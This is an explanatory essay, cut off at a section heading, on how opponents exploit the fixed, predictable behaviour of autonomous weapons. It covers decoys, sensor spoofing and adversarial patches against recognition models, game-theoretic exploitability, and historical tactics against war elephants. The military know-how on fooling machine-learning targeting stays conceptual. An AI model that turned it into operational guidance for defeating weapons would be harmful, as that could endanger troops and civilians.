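# How adversaries defeat autonomous combat systems by exploiting their predictable behaviour

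## What autonomous weapons are and where their behaviour is fixed

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have used simple kinds since the early 1980s, such as guns that protect ships from missiles. Newer kinds carry software that has learned from pictures to recognise tanks. Both kinds respond to certain inputs in fixed ways. For example, a drone with tank-recognition software dives at whatever the software classifies as a tank, even if it isn't one. A behavioural regularity is a response that a system reliably gives to a certain kind of input, and that an opponent can therefore anticipate.

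Opponents look for regularities in a weapon's behaviour because each may allow a countermeasure, which is anything they do to make the weapon less effective. The practice is older than computers. Armies worked out how war elephants would react to fright, and later what homing weapons would follow. Game theorists measure this advantage as exploitability, which is how much more an opponent gains by knowing a player's strategy than it could gain against the best possible strategy. Armed forces use red teams, groups authorised to attack their own side's system, to try to find weaknesses before the enemy does.

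### Who selects the target

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for the US Congress, notes that there is no internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapons. The United States has had its own definition since 2012, in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The version that took effect on 25 January 2023, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, applies the term to any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

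The definitions given here date from 2023 and may have changed since. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The update was due in early September and was still pending on 24 July, according to an article in Just Security.

These definitions depend on the human's role in choosing targets and hardly at all on the hardware, a point that *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also stresses. A person on the ground flies a remotely piloted aircraft and chooses what it hits. Human Rights Watch (2023) therefore classes remotely operated armed drones as semi-autonomous weapons, the US Defense Department's term for weapons meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected.

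Automatic terminal guidance falls in the same category. The operator picks the target, and the weapon steers itself over the last stretch of its flight. One example, according to Just Security, is the Switchblade 600, a small munition whose operator gives up control only at the final dive.

The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less clear for "fire and forget" missiles, which search for their target after launch. The Department of Defense counts them as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. This restricts how crews use the missile, but the missile itself will home on whatever meets its criteria. A munition sent to find any example of "a particular model of tank" is autonomous, because the department does not accept a type of vehicle as a specific target. The label matters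 less to an opponent than the moment when human choice ends. After that moment, many of the same tricks work against homing missiles and autonomous weapons, so the long record of decoys against missiles is also evidence about autonomous weapons.

Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official maintained that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. The standard in the 2023 text is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can meet by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets.

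### One engagement in five steps

Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, described a modern engagement to Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Someone launches a loitering munition, a small aircraft that searches an area and destroys itself on its target. It arrives, turns on a seeker and checks one image after another for a Russian tank. It attacks if an image matches and otherwise moves on.

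An autonomous weapon starts by sensing its surroundings. Its sensors may include a camera, a thermal imager, a radar or a satellite-navigation receiver, each of which registers one kind of energy and misses the rest. Each sensor's response is predictable. A thermal imager, for example, registers heat from any source. An opponent can jam a sensor by drowning out the signal it needs, or spoof it by feeding it a false signal that the system treats as real. Designers often respond with sensor fusion, which combines several kinds of sensor so that one can correct another. Fusion makes deception harder, but it requires a rule for cases where the sensors disagree, and an opponent can study that rule too.

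The software then has to recognise what the signal shows. In older weapons, engineers wrote the test themselves, using criteria such as an object's speed and course. In newer ones, a trained model identifies the object. The predictable part is the set of features that count as a target. A weapon can miss a real target (a false negative) or mistake something else for a target (a false positive). A tank crew hopes to be missed, while an army that wants the enemy to use up its munitions hopes for false positives.

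Recognition usually produces a score, so the system needs a decision rule that sets how high the score must be before it attacks, which of several candidates it attacks first, and where attacks are off limits. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. A threshold can eliminate both errors only if the scores of targets and non-targets don't overlap, and camouflage and decoys both work by bringing those scores closer together. Designers can't solve this by building a weapon that rarely attacks, because the Department of Defense states that minimising failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging. Troops can observe the effects of the decision rule by watching which vehicles a drone attacks and which it passes over.

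When a weapon attacks, there are patterns in how it moves and what it uses up. A munition may approach in a characteristic way, and it can attack only once because it destroys itself. A gun can fire many times but has a limited magazine. Each attack on the wrong object leaves fewer munitions or rounds to use against the real target.

Finally, designers fix a system's fallback behaviour, which is what it does when it loses a signal or cannot decide. It may stop, land or return. The 2023 directive requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area to end it or ask the operator. This is a sound safety rule, but it lets an opponent force an abort by preventing the weapon from completing the engagement within those limits. Some Ukrainian drones have the opposite fallback. Horowitz told Schneider that if jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre, the drone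 can continue to a target from a library of things it may hit. Jamming that would have stopped a piloted drone instead hands the attack to a recognition model. Designers have to choose between these responses in advance, and opponents can discover the choice through repeated encounters.

### How a recognition model learns

Engineers train a recognition model on a large number of images that people have labelled, for example as tank, truck or empty field, rather than writing rules for what a tank looks like. The model receives each image as a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of its pixels, and combines them through many adjustable weights into a score for each label. At first the scores are arbitrary. A training procedure measures how far they are from the correct label, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over the whole collection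 many times. The developers then typically freeze the weights and install the same model in every weapon.

A frozen model of this kind gives the same score whenever it receives the same image. Horowitz called the tank-finder "a deterministic algorithm trained on a very exquisite dataset". It follows a fixed rule just as a hand-written program does, although its makers cannot read the rule off the weights and have to discover much of it by trial, as an enemy would. Because the copies are identical, there is also a danger of shared failure, one weakness that defeats every copy of a system at once. (Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, play no part here. Horowitz told Schneider that they were not ready for autonomous weapons and that the Pentagon was not using them in that way.)

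During training, a model learns whatever patterns separated the labels in the examples. These may be tracks and a gun barrel, but they may equally be a shadow, a shade of green or a dirt road that happened to appear with tanks in the pictures. Such patterns work well within the training distribution, which is the range of cases represented in the data, but may fail outside it. If nearly all the pictures showed intact tanks on summer fields, the model will still produce a score for a tank under snow and netting, because its weights turn any image into numbers, but its training gives no grounds to trust that score. Many models must also divide their confidence among the labels they know, so they can confidently label an object "tank" even when it is unlike anything in the data.

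Surroundings matter for the same reason. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), a former Army Ranger platoon leader, contrasts the open sky, where few things resemble a target, with a street in a ruined city, full of rubble, burnt-out vehicles, civilians and hidden fighters. Ramos argues from experience and gives no measurements, but his argument fits the way models learn, because any collection of pictures covers less of a more varied scene. Whether this will last is disputed. Ramos cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, among those who expect more data and computing power to close such gaps, and replies that some of the problems are not problems of data. More data widens the training distribution, but it helps less against an enemy who can look for whatever the new data left out, which is why the directive calls for tests of how quickly developers can reprogram a system.

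An opponent can deliberately choose the kind of unfamiliar cases that weather produces by chance. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a trained model misreads it, and an adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern that has this effect in the physical world. An attack is called white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the model and black-box if the attacker has no access to it. This difference matters when judging experiments because an enemy in the field will seldom have the other side's software.

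The White House memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform as required "under given conditions", and robustness as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. A weapon can be very reliable but not very robust, and its opponent has a strong incentive to change the conditions.

People misread scenes too. In August 2009, in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, radio intercepts and reports from snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated to Ramos that enemy fighters were closing in. Ramos authorised fire, the platoon engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Any comparison between weapons and soldiers has to count errors like this one. But another platoon leader might have hesitated or asked a different question, whereas every copy of a weapon's model would make the same mistake when given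 the same input.

### Three families of exploitation

A decoy is an object or signal that imitates a real target so that the weapon attacks it instead. An opponent spoofs a sensor by giving it false information, which the weapon then acts on. An induced behavioural failure is a panic-like breakdown, provoked by an opponent, in which a system freezes, flees, aborts or harms its own side.

A machine "panics" when it follows one of its rules in a situation where the rule does damage. The word is borrowed from animals and doesn't imply that the machine feels anything. The families also partly overlap. For example, a false radar echo serves as a decoy but works by spoofing.

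The Department of Defense lists "jamming, spoofing, decoys" as causes of weapon failure, along with coding errors and broken communications. The list has no separate entry for induced breakdowns, which fall under other enemy actions. In a letter on the coming update, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that the United States could lose access to foreign bases or airspace after an incident with an autonomous weapon. He said this raises the risk that adversaries will deliberately cause such an incident by manipulating systems that the military has fielded in haste.

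### What a human still decides in current systems

About 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, by Horowitz's count. The standard example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships. When more missiles are coming in than people can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that picks out the missiles and fires at them without a person deciding on each shot. Under the directive, a weapon that works this way is "operator-supervised" if an operator can still step in.

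With a missile built to destroy radars, the human decision comes earlier and is final. A pilot who believes a certain radar is a legitimate target launches the missile, which flies some distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and homes in on it without supervision. Horowitz pointed out to Schneider that the radar might be on the roof of a school, and nothing in this process would reveal that.

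In AI-assisted strike drones, software can take over from the pilot during the flight. Ukrainian pilots steer attack drones by video link and choose the target themselves while the link holds. In versions with last-mile autonomy, software can finish the attack without them. This is terminal guidance if the pilot had already chosen the vehicle, but a drone that picks one from its library after losing contact meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. Whether the same drone counts as one can therefore depend on when the jamming begins. The Hornet, a strike drone that opposing troops have tried to confuse with paint, also relies on AI assistance.

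In 2023 the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, let machine-learning software fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The tests were still far from combat, since safety pilots on board the X-62A could take over at any moment and the aircraft fired no live weapons. The software chose the manoeuvres, but people had chosen the opponent, the airspace and the rules of the exercise.

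## Theory: why a fixed rule can be exploited

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. It can measure how much an opponent gains by knowing a rule. A simple example is a game with one guard, one attacker and two routes into a base. The guard can cover only one route each day. The attacker picks a route without seeing where the guard is, and succeeds if the guard is on the other one.

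### The guarding game

Suppose the attacker has learned the guard's habits. If the guard always covers the north route, the attacker goes south and succeeds every time. If the guard covers the north on a random 70 percent of days, the attacker still goes south and succeeds 70 percent of the time. If the guard splits the days evenly and at random, either route works half the time, so knowing the guard's habits doesn't help the attacker.

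| Guard's habit | Informed attacker's success rate | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Always north | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| North 70 percent, south 30 percent | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Even split | 0.5 | 0 |

If the guard covers the north with probability *p*, the attacker succeeds with probability *p* by going south and 1 − *p* by going north. An attacker who knows *p* takes the route with the higher chance of success. That chance is lowest when *p* is one half, so the guard can hold the attacker to 0.5 but no lower. The attacker can also guarantee 0.5, whatever the guard does, by tossing a coin to choose the route. Because the lowest limit the guard can impose equals the highest chance the attacker can guarantee, 0.5 is the value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two quantities are always equal in a finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, provided both may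 randomise. His result is called the minimax theorem because the guard minimises the attacker's maximum chance of success.

*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines exploitability as the gap between the value of the game and a strategy's worst-case payoff. The last column of the table lists this gap. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) instead averages the gap over all the players, so the 70–30 guard facing a coin-tossing attacker would score 0.1.

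The even split is also a fixed rule, but it is safe even if the attacker knows it completely, because the attacker can't use it to predict where the guard will be today. A guard who alternates daily between north and south also spends half the time on each route, but an attacker who has noticed the pattern wins every time. A frozen recognition model is closer to the alternating guard, since the same image always produces the same score.

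The best mixture sometimes favours one route. If success on the north route is worth three times as much to the attacker as success on the south, the guard should cover the north on three days out of four. An attack in the north then has a one-in-four chance of gaining three units, and an attack in the south has a three-in-four chance of gaining one, so the attacker expects 0.75 units from either route.

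The game also shows how a test can mislead. A guard who always covers the north has a perfect record against an attacker who always goes north. *Modular Discovery* gives this as the reason for measuring exploitability, since trials against fixed opponents "can reward brittle agents". A weapon that does well against a standard set of targets on a test range has passed this kind of trial.

Exploiting an opponent's habit can make the attacker predictable too. If the attacker always goes south because the guard favours the north, a guard who notices can move south and stop every attack. In computer experiments, *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) found that one method of playing against error-prone opponents was highly exploitable by a rational opponent, while another was much less exploitable. An army that relies on one trick against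 a weapon runs the same risk if the weapon's makers find out.

Police have applied this theory at Los Angeles International Airport, where a program called ARMOR has randomised road checkpoints and dog patrols since 2007. Planners of such patrols assume that an intruder already knows everything about the patrol plan, which is the worst case, according to *Who Let the Guards Out* (2024). Whether ARMOR made the airport safer is hard to establish because attacks are so rare. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports that police seized significantly more firearms and drugs after ARMOR was introduced, and that they kept using it for ten years. This is encouraging, but seizures don't measure how well the patrols prevent attacks, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of randomising from other changes at the airport.

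### Decoys and Bayes' rule

An opponent who cannot predict where a weapon will search can still benefit from knowing what it accepts as a target. Suppose the weapon's classifier, the part of the software that labels objects, accepts 90 percent of real targets and 10 percent of dummies. In an area with 10 real targets and 10 dummies, it accepts nine targets and one dummy, so 90 percent of the weapon's attacks are on real targets. If the opponent adds 80 dummies, the classifier accepts nine targets and nine dummies, and half the attacks are wasted even though the classifier is as accurate as before.

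Under Bayes' rule, the odds that an accepted object is real equal the odds before classification multiplied by how many times as likely the classifier is to accept a target as a dummy. With 10 targets and 90 dummies, the starting odds are 1 to 9. The classifier is nine times as likely to accept a target, so the odds after acceptance are 1 to 1. The opponent can worsen these odds by adding dummies, which lowers the starting odds, or by making them more convincing, which makes acceptance weaker evidence that an object is real. If the classifier accepted half of the 90 dummies, the system would attack 45 of them along with the nine real targets, and only one attack in six would be aimed at a real target.

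The weapon's makers can raise the score an object needs before the weapon attacks it. Suppose the stricter setting accepts 2 percent of dummies but only 60 percent of real targets. The weapons would now attack six real targets and about two dummies, a much better ratio, but four real targets would escape instead of one. Which setting is better depends partly on how many munitions the army has. Assume that every munition destroys whatever it attacks and that no two attack the same object. With 18 munitions, the looser setting destroys nine real targets and the stricter one six. With only nine munitions, the looser setting destroys four or five and the stricter one still destroys six. An army short of munitions may therefore be better off with the stricter setting, but at that setting it cannot destroy the other four targets however many munitions it buys later.

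These calculations treat each dummy as an independent chance of error, which probably overstates the weapon's performance. If a frozen model accepts a dummy as real, it will tend to accept an identical one seen from the same angle and in the same light. The 10 percent figure is an average over designs and conditions, and an opponent can copy whatever worked better than average. The calculations also leave out the prices of dummies and munitions, which determine whether the exchange is worth making.

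An air-defence system that encounters far more friendly aircraft than enemy targets can make serious errors even when no enemy has arranged the imbalance. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the think tank CNAS, describes how the US Army's Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in two of its 11 engagements. The army had deployed 60 Patriot batteries, and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. A Pentagon task force estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny error rate could lead to a shootdown.

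### One weakness in every copy

If each of 100 weapons has an independent 1 percent chance of failing on a given day, from a fault such as a loose wire or a bad battery, then on average one fails per day. None fails on about 37 percent of days, and more than four fail on only about one day in 300. The chance that all 100 fail on the same day is 1 in 10²⁰⁰.

If 100 identical copies instead share a weakness to a condition that arises on 1 percent of days and defeats them all, the average is still one failure per day. But nothing goes wrong on 99 days out of 100, and the whole force fails on the remaining day. A test report that gave only the average failure rate would be the same for both forces.

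An enemy makes the difference much larger. Loose wires stay rare whatever the enemy does, and finding one helps against only one weapon. When the weapons share a weakness, the 1 percent measures how often the condition that triggers the failure arises by accident. An enemy who discovers that condition may be able to create it whenever it chooses, and the 1 percent is then no longer a guide to how often the weapons will fail.

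Scharre's argument rests on reasoning and on accidents with other complex systems, because the weapons it concerns mostly didn't exist yet in 2016. He argues that soldiers vary so much that thousands of them are unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. He wants militaries to add up the damage that all the copies of a weapon in operation could do if they failed at once. His greatest worry is mass fratricide, in which many weapons attack their own side, perhaps because an enemy has manipulated them.

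That is true of the details of a mistake, but soldiers share training and habits, as Scharre's own account of the Patriot shows. In the first shootdown, the system misidentified a British Tornado as a radar-seeking missile, and the human operator approved the attack. An internal army investigation later criticised the Patriot crews' culture of "trusting the system without question". Crews who all trust the machine add little protection against an error that all the machines share. They could still stop firing once they realised what had happened, and Scharre credits them with keeping two accidents from becoming many.

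Shared failures can also occur inside a single weapon that combines several sensors. If a camera and a radar each miss a decoy 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both miss it only 1 percent of the time. An object that deceives both sensors removes most of that benefit. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and Scharre illustrates it with the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. The plant had protection against earthquakes, power cuts and floods. In 2011 one earthquake cut the power and caused a tsunami that flowed over the flood walls and knocked out 12 of the 13 backup generators.

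Armies could reduce the number of weapons that a single trick defeats by installing different recognition models in different weapons. If 100 weapons were split evenly among four models, a trick that worked on only one model would defeat 25 of them. The benefit shrinks if the models learned from similar pictures and share blind spots. The army must also test and maintain all four models.

### Predictable to the operator, predictable to the enemy

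Commanders want to know what a weapon will do before they release it. Scharre divides control over an autonomous system into two abilities: predicting its behaviour, including when it will fail, and correcting its failures. Commanders can't correct a weapon that is out of contact, so they have to rely on prediction. Lawyers need prediction too, because nobody can judge in advance whether an attack will be lawful without a fair idea of what the weapon will hit. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) compares the same opaque recognition software in two settings. If a person decides what happens next, a wrong identification has no effect unless that person acts on it, but in an autonomous weapon it can lead directly to an attack that nobody can stop.

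An enemy who can predict how a system will behave can trick it into acting in a certain way, which Scharre calls "behavioral hacking". Unlike ordinary hacking, it doesn't require access to the software. The stock market crash of 6 May 2010 is a possible example. The Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Five years later US prosecutors charged a London trader with market manipulation, and a federal regulator held that the trader's conduct had helped to create the conditions for the crash. Other researchers point to several causes, so the case is weak evidence that manipulation alone can set off a collapse. Stock exchanges can suspend trading when prices fall too fast, but Scharre points out that in war nobody has the authority to halt the fighting.

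*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations disarmament research institute UNIDIR, argues that how predictable a weapon needs to be depends on the particular use. It says a system should be both predictable, doing what people expect, and understandable, acting for reasons they can follow. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a later summary of the institute's work, explains that neither quality is static or universally measurable. How well people can anticipate a system depends on their capacity to understand it and on the environment in which it operates.

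A weapon can be more predictable to one side than to the other. Its operators have manuals, test results and perhaps the software itself, while the enemy may have only a few sightings. But Scharre notes that a complex system may behave predictably in most conditions and still leave its users unsure where it will begin to fail. Enemy troops who have watched the weapon fail in mud and smoke may know those limits better than operators who trained with it on a clean range.

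Some critics would rule out unpredictability almost entirely. In IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, comments to governments in 2016, the ethicist Wendell Wallach called it foolhardy to deploy systems that can alter their own programming. A campaign page, *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, describes the weapons as "unpredictable by design" so that they can stay ahead of enemy systems. That is not true of all autonomous weapons, since Horowitz's tank-finder is deterministic.

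### Varying tactics inside fixed limits

A designer could try to satisfy both sides of this dispute by fixing what a weapon may do and randomising how it does it. The guard in the game works this way. The commander knows that the guard will be on one of two routes, but the attacker cannot tell which. The International Committee of the Red Cross supports fixing what a weapon may do. It says in *Autonomy, Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* that limits on a system's task, surroundings, time and area of operation can make the consequences of using it more predictable. Randomising how a system acts has been studied in a body of work on robot patrols. *A Stochastic Surveillance Stackelberg Game* (2023) designs random routes for an "omniscient" attacker, who knows the patrol strategy but still cannot predict the next move.

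Varying behaviour works best for movement. A drone can change its route, its arrival time and the order in which it searches an area without changing what it is allowed to attack. This prevents an enemy from ambushing it on a familiar path.

Recognition is much harder to randomise. A dummy that gets a high score will get it whichever direction the drone comes from, unless the new angle reveals the difference. The designer could vary the threshold at random, but then the weapon would sometimes attack on weaker evidence, which commanders and lawyers want to rule out, and sometimes fail to attack a clear target. The limits on where and when the weapon may attack are also predictable. An opponent who learns that it never attacks within a certain zone can move vehicles there, and one who learns its time limit can wait until it expires.

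In the guarding game, randomising evenly between the routes protects against an informed attacker, but a fixed rule can work better against an uninformed one. If four attackers in five take the north route out of habit, a guard who always covers the north stops 80 percent of them, while a guard who splits evenly stops only 50 percent.

A random element also increases the amount of testing needed. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) notes that testers cannot try every condition even for ordinary machine-learning models, whose output may change sharply after a small change in the input. One trial shows what a system with a deterministic rule does with one exact input, but if the rule is random, testers need about 300 trials without a failure before they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent. They must repeat those trials for each new condition.

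Friendly troops also find it harder to avoid a weapon when they cannot predict its movements, and investigators cannot reconstruct an attack unless the weapon recorded its random choices. Those choices have to stay secret and differ from one copy of the weapon to the next. Otherwise an enemy who works out the sequence in one copy can predict all the others.

### How fast an opponent learns, and whether it can act

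Exploitability is measured against an opponent who already knows the strategy. *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter* (2019), for example, lets the attacker watch the patrols for as long as he likes before striking. Real opponents have to learn from what they happen to see, and the guarding game illustrates the difference. Suppose the attacker assumes that the guard favours one route, watches for some days, and then takes whichever route the guard covered less often. Against the 70–30 guard, this attacker succeeds 58 percent of the time after one day's observation, 63 percent after five and 66 percent after nine. He reaches the full 70 percent only if he knows for certain which route the guard favours. Against a guard who always covers the same route, he succeeds every time after one day's observation.

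In a war the observations are less clear, and people may die making them. Troops often don't know whether a drone passed a vehicle because its software failed to recognise the vehicle, because it had already selected another target or because an operator intervened. A software update can also make earlier observations useless. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, told Breaking Defense (2017) that analysts could guess a new Russian tank's capabilities by watching it on parade, but would learn the true nature of an adversary's new AI only in battle. If he is right, the first side to meet a new weapon suffers most of the losses involved in learning about it.

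Laboratory attackers have a much easier task than an army would. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022), the attacker cannot inspect the opposing program but can train against a fixed copy of it. Attackers with this kind of access have beaten strong game-playing software with simple strategies. An army would need a captured weapon, or a good imitation, to practise in the same way.

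Knowledge of a rule is also useless to an opponent who cannot act on it. The attacker who knows that the guard is in the north still needs a vehicle that can use the southern road. Even in theoretical models, information does not always help. *Continuous Patrolling Games* (2020) mentions two earlier models in which the attacker could know that a patroller was near, and the knowledge helped in only one. Real adversaries may also choose badly. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) reports that defenders in a large field trial of randomised patrols did better when they modelled their adversaries as imperfectly rational. A strategy designed for a perfectly rational opponent can therefore be needlessly cautious against an ordinary one, and a defender can learn which kind it faces only from records of actual encounters.

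## Historical record: how armies defeated elephants and dogs

The longest record of soldiers exploiting a weapon's habits concerns animals. Armies used war elephants for more than two thousand years in India and for about three centuries around the Mediterranean. A driver, or mahout, sat on the elephant's neck and gave commands, but the animal decided where to put its feet and whom to strike. Frightened elephants often stopped obeying, and enemies learned what frightened them.

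*War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) describes elephants as an early autonomous weapon and argues that combat AI needs skilled handlers, as elephants did. Feldman and Dant work for a defence contractor and Dreany for the US Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory. Most of the paper's historical examples come from a modern book by John Kistler. Several of them differ from older accounts, sometimes in ways that change what they show.

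### From the Hydaspes to Gaza

In 326 BC Alexander the Great fought the Indian king Porus beside the river Hydaspes, in what is now Pakistan. Arrian's *Anabasis*, the best surviving account, was written in the second century AD but draws on the lost histories of two men who had served under Alexander. Porus had placed elephants in front of his infantry. Alexander's troops shot many of the drivers and wounded the animals, while his cavalry drove Porus's men back among them. The elephants, in pain and without drivers, trampled whoever was close. The Macedonians had room to step aside, but Porus's men were packed together and suffered most. Alexander won and captured the surviving elephants.

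Feldman and colleagues describe a very similar scene, in which crowded elephants lose their mahouts and lash out at their own side, but they place it in Alexander's battle against the Persian king Darius in 331 BC. Arrian mentions only about 15 elephants in Darius's army, gives them no part in the fighting, and says the Macedonians captured them in the Persian camp. Feldman and colleagues have probably attached events from the Hydaspes to the wrong battle, so the pattern they describe is real but their account is not a second example of it.

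They also say that Alexander's infantry had no experience of elephants when they met those of Porus. The British Library's *Alexander the Great versus the elephants*, which follows the Roman historian Curtius, says the troops already knew the animals because an Indian ruler had given Alexander 56 of them. Marching beside tame elephants would have let soldiers see how the animals moved and what upset them, though it was poor practice for fighting hostile ones.

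Ptolemy and Seleucus, two of Alexander's officers at the Hydaspes, fought elephants again at Gaza in 312 BC, when Demetrius, the son of a rival general, brought more than 40 against them. Diodorus of Sicily describes the battle in his *Library of History*. He writes that elephants were almost irresistible on smooth ground but had tender feet. Ptolemy and Seleucus therefore set up a barrier of iron spikes joined by chains, and told their archers and javelin throwers to aim at both the elephants and the riders. The mahouts goaded the animals forward onto the spikes. Ptolemy's men shot most of the mahouts and captured every elephant, and most of Demetrius's cavalry then fled.

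Feldman and colleagues mention neither the spikes nor the archers, and say instead that Seleucus led his horsemen round the elephants to an unprotected flank. This is partly right, since Diodorus does describe Ptolemy and Seleucus riding round the end of the enemy line, but he attributes the elephants' defeat to the barrier. Gaza is therefore a better example of exploitation than Feldman and colleagues suggest, because Ptolemy and Seleucus knew in advance that elephants could not cross ground that hurt their feet and that mahouts would drive them at it anyway, and they prepared for both.

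Diodorus wrote more than 250 years after the battle. Historians generally think he relied here on Hieronymus of Cardia, who served Demetrius's family and lived through these wars. Hieronymus was on the losing side, so he had little reason to flatter Ptolemy, but blaming a clever device could have made the defeat less embarrassing.

### Burning pigs and the first retraining

Around 266 BC, King Antigonus Gonatas of Macedon used elephants in his siege of the Greek city of Megara. According to Polyaenus's *Stratagems*, the Megarians smeared pigs with pitch, set fire to them and released them among the elephants. The pigs shrieked and ran, and the elephants fled in different directions. Feldman and colleagues add that this ended the siege, but Polyaenus doesn't say that it did, or what happened to the city.

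The evidence that the Megarians used burning pigs against elephants is moderate at best. Polyaenus wrote more than four centuries after the event and collected unusual stratagems. *Polyaenus Strat. 8.23.5 and Caesar's British Elephant* offers some support for his reliability, noting that most of the military incidents in his book also appear in other sources. Here the other source is Aelian, who wrote even later and collected curious facts about animals. Gerrard, in *Were pigs set on fire to fight elephants?*, points out that the two accounts share so many details that they probably go back to the same earlier text. They therefore count as one source. Gerrard also asks how the Megarians made burning pigs run towards the elephants and not back into the city.

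Gerrard nevertheless rates the story half true, because the behaviour it depends on is plausible. Several ancient writers say that elephants feared the squealing of pigs, and the historian H. H. Scullard saw no zoological reason to doubt it. Aelian also reports that the Romans used pigs and rams to scare off King Pyrrhus's elephants in 275 BC, apparently at Beneventum in Italy. The main accounts of that war don't mention this, but a bronze bar from central Italy, an early form of money, has an elephant on one side and a pig on the other. If the Romans did use pigs, the Megarians may have heard about it and added fire.

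After burning pigs defeated his elephants at Megara, Polyaenus says, Antigonus ordered his Indian trainers to keep pigs among the elephants so that they would get used to the sight and the noise. In modern terms, he added pigs to the training distribution. Polyaenus doesn't report whether it worked. Living with ordinary pigs wouldn't have prepared the elephants for fire, so even if they stopped fearing pigs, they might still have feared burning ones.

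About a century later, King Perseus of Macedon faced a similar problem, because he expected his horses to panic when they met Roman elephants. Polyaenus writes that Perseus had lifelike wooden elephants built, with a trumpeter inside each to imitate the noise, and that the horses learned to stand their ground. Perseus also formed a special unit of soldiers to fight elephants, but Livy says in his *History of Rome* that it proved useless at the battle of Pydna in 168 BC, where Perseus lost his kingdom. Armies that prepare against a copy of an enemy weapon, now as then, can't know what the copy leaves out until they face the real weapon.

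### The lanes at Zama

In 202 BC, at Zama in North Africa, the Carthaginian general Hannibal opened his last battle against Rome with a charge of more than 80 elephants. The fullest account is in the *Histories* of Polybius. Roman companies usually stood in a chequerboard pattern, with each gap in one line covered by a company in the line behind. The Roman commander, Scipio, instead placed them directly behind one another, which left straight lanes through the whole army. He filled the lanes with light infantry, who had orders to retreat along them or step aside when the elephants came.

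Scipio's plan relied on elephants preferring an open path to a solid mass of men. Noise also helped him, because the trumpets frightened some of the elephants back into Hannibal's own Numidian cavalry, and Scipio's allies charged the disordered horsemen. The other elephants attacked Scipio's light infantry and killed many of them. Some of these elephants then escaped down the lanes, while others ran off to the side under a shower of javelins. Scipio's cavalry on that wing used the confusion to drive away the horsemen facing them.

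The lanes therefore only reduced the damage, and they didn't win the battle alone. The infantry fought evenly until the Roman and allied cavalry returned and struck Hannibal's army from behind. The elephants had helped the Romans win by helping to clear Hannibal's own cavalry from the field.

Polybius was well placed to learn what happened at Zama. He knew Laelius, who had commanded part of Scipio's cavalry there, and he was close to Scipio's adoptive grandson. These connections also gave him reason to praise Scipio's foresight. Livy, writing nearly two centuries after the battle, tells much the same story, but he used Polybius as a source, so his agreement adds little evidence. Some modern historians suspect that Hannibal's elephants were recent captures with little training. If they are right, part of what Polybius credits to Scipio's plan was due to that lack of training.

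### An early emergency stop

Five years before Zama, Hannibal's brother Hasdrubal led an army with elephants into Italy and died fighting the Romans at the river Metaurus. Livy writes that the mahouts each carried a chisel and a mallet. If an elephant ran wild among its own troops, its mahout killed it by driving the chisel into its neck just behind the head. Livy credits Hasdrubal with introducing the practice and says that the mahouts killed more of the elephants that day than the enemy did.

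Killing a panicked elephant was an emergency stop. It destroyed an elephant that had taken years to rear and train, and removed any chance that the animal would calm down and fight again. It also helped the Romans, who only had to frighten an elephant badly enough for its own driver to kill it. The killing protected Hasdrubal's infantry from being trampled, but it was worthwhile only if the panic would have done his army more harm than losing the elephant.

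The stop also worked only while the mahout was alive, in his seat and able to judge within seconds that the animal was beyond control. At the Hydaspes and at Gaza, enemy archers had shot the mahouts first. Polybius's shorter account of the Metaurus suggests that Hasdrubal's elephants could lose their mahouts too. He says that six elephants died with their men and four broke through the lines and were later caught without their drivers. He doesn't mention chisels, and his elephants, trapped between the two armies and struck by many javelins, disrupted both sides equally. His version is earlier than Livy's and hard to reconcile with it. The chisel may have existed but been less effective than Livy says.

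### The drugged elephants of 1023

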